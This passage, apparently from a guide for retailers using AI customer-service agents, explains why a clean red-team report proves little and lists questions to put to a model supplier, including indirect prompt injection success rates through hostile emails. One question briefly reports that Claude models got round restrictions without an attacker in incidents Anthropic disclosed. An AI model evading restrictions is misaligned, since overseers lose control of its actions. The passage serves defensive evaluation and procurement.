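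The stronger objection to the narrow focus is that people may conclude too much from a clean report. If the testers find no way to get a forbidden refund, the retailer might announce on its website that its AI "passed independent red teaming". But the test supports a claim only about three objectives, one version of the model and ten days of attacks. It doesn't show that the model is safe in general, and the result may not hold for the next thing the retailer builds with it. If the retailer later gives the same model access to its servers to fix software faults, the model's ability to break into networks will matter, and nobody at the retailer will have tested it.

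A retailer can just as easily make the opposite mistake and skip its own test because its supplier cites outside evaluators, a risk framework and a long system card. None of those evaluators tested whether the retailer's tool checks who owns an order before displaying it.

### What to ask the model supplier

The retailer can fill some of the gap by asking its model supplier the following questions, preferably before it signs the contract:

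- Which exact version did you test for severe risks, and is it the version we will use? The UK institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so even a recent result may not describe the product on sale.
- What level did the model reach in your risk framework, and which safeguards does that decision depend on? Are all of them active when we use the model through your developer interface?
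- Who tested the model from outside your company, what access did they have, and may they publish what they found?
- How often does indirect prompt injection succeed after one, ten and a hundred attempts, with tools like ours and attackers who adapt?
- What has the model done without an attacker? The retailer should ask about agents that get round restrictions, as Claude models did in the incidents Anthropic reported in October, and about any tests of agents working in teams.
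- How much notice will you give before you change the model or its safeguards, and can we stay on the old version while we retest?
- What happens to our service if you discover a severe risk? OpenAI paused some of its own work on Astra within a day of its conclusion in August, and a shop whose refunds depend on one model needs another way to pay them.
- Will you tell us about incidents that affect our version, and whom do we call if we discover one ourselves?

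A small company may not get a personal reply from the supplier, but it should find answers to several of these questions in the supplier's system card and contract. Developers who sign the transparency chapter of the EU's code also commit to giving companies that build on their models information about the models' abilities and limits.

If the supplier has no figures for prompt injection, the retailer should assume that hostile emails will sometimes work and spend its money on the checks in its tools. If the supplier can't say which safeguards are active, the retailer should test for them itself, starting with those its agent relies on. It is more serious if the supplier refuses to give notice of changes, because it could release a new version the day after testing ends.
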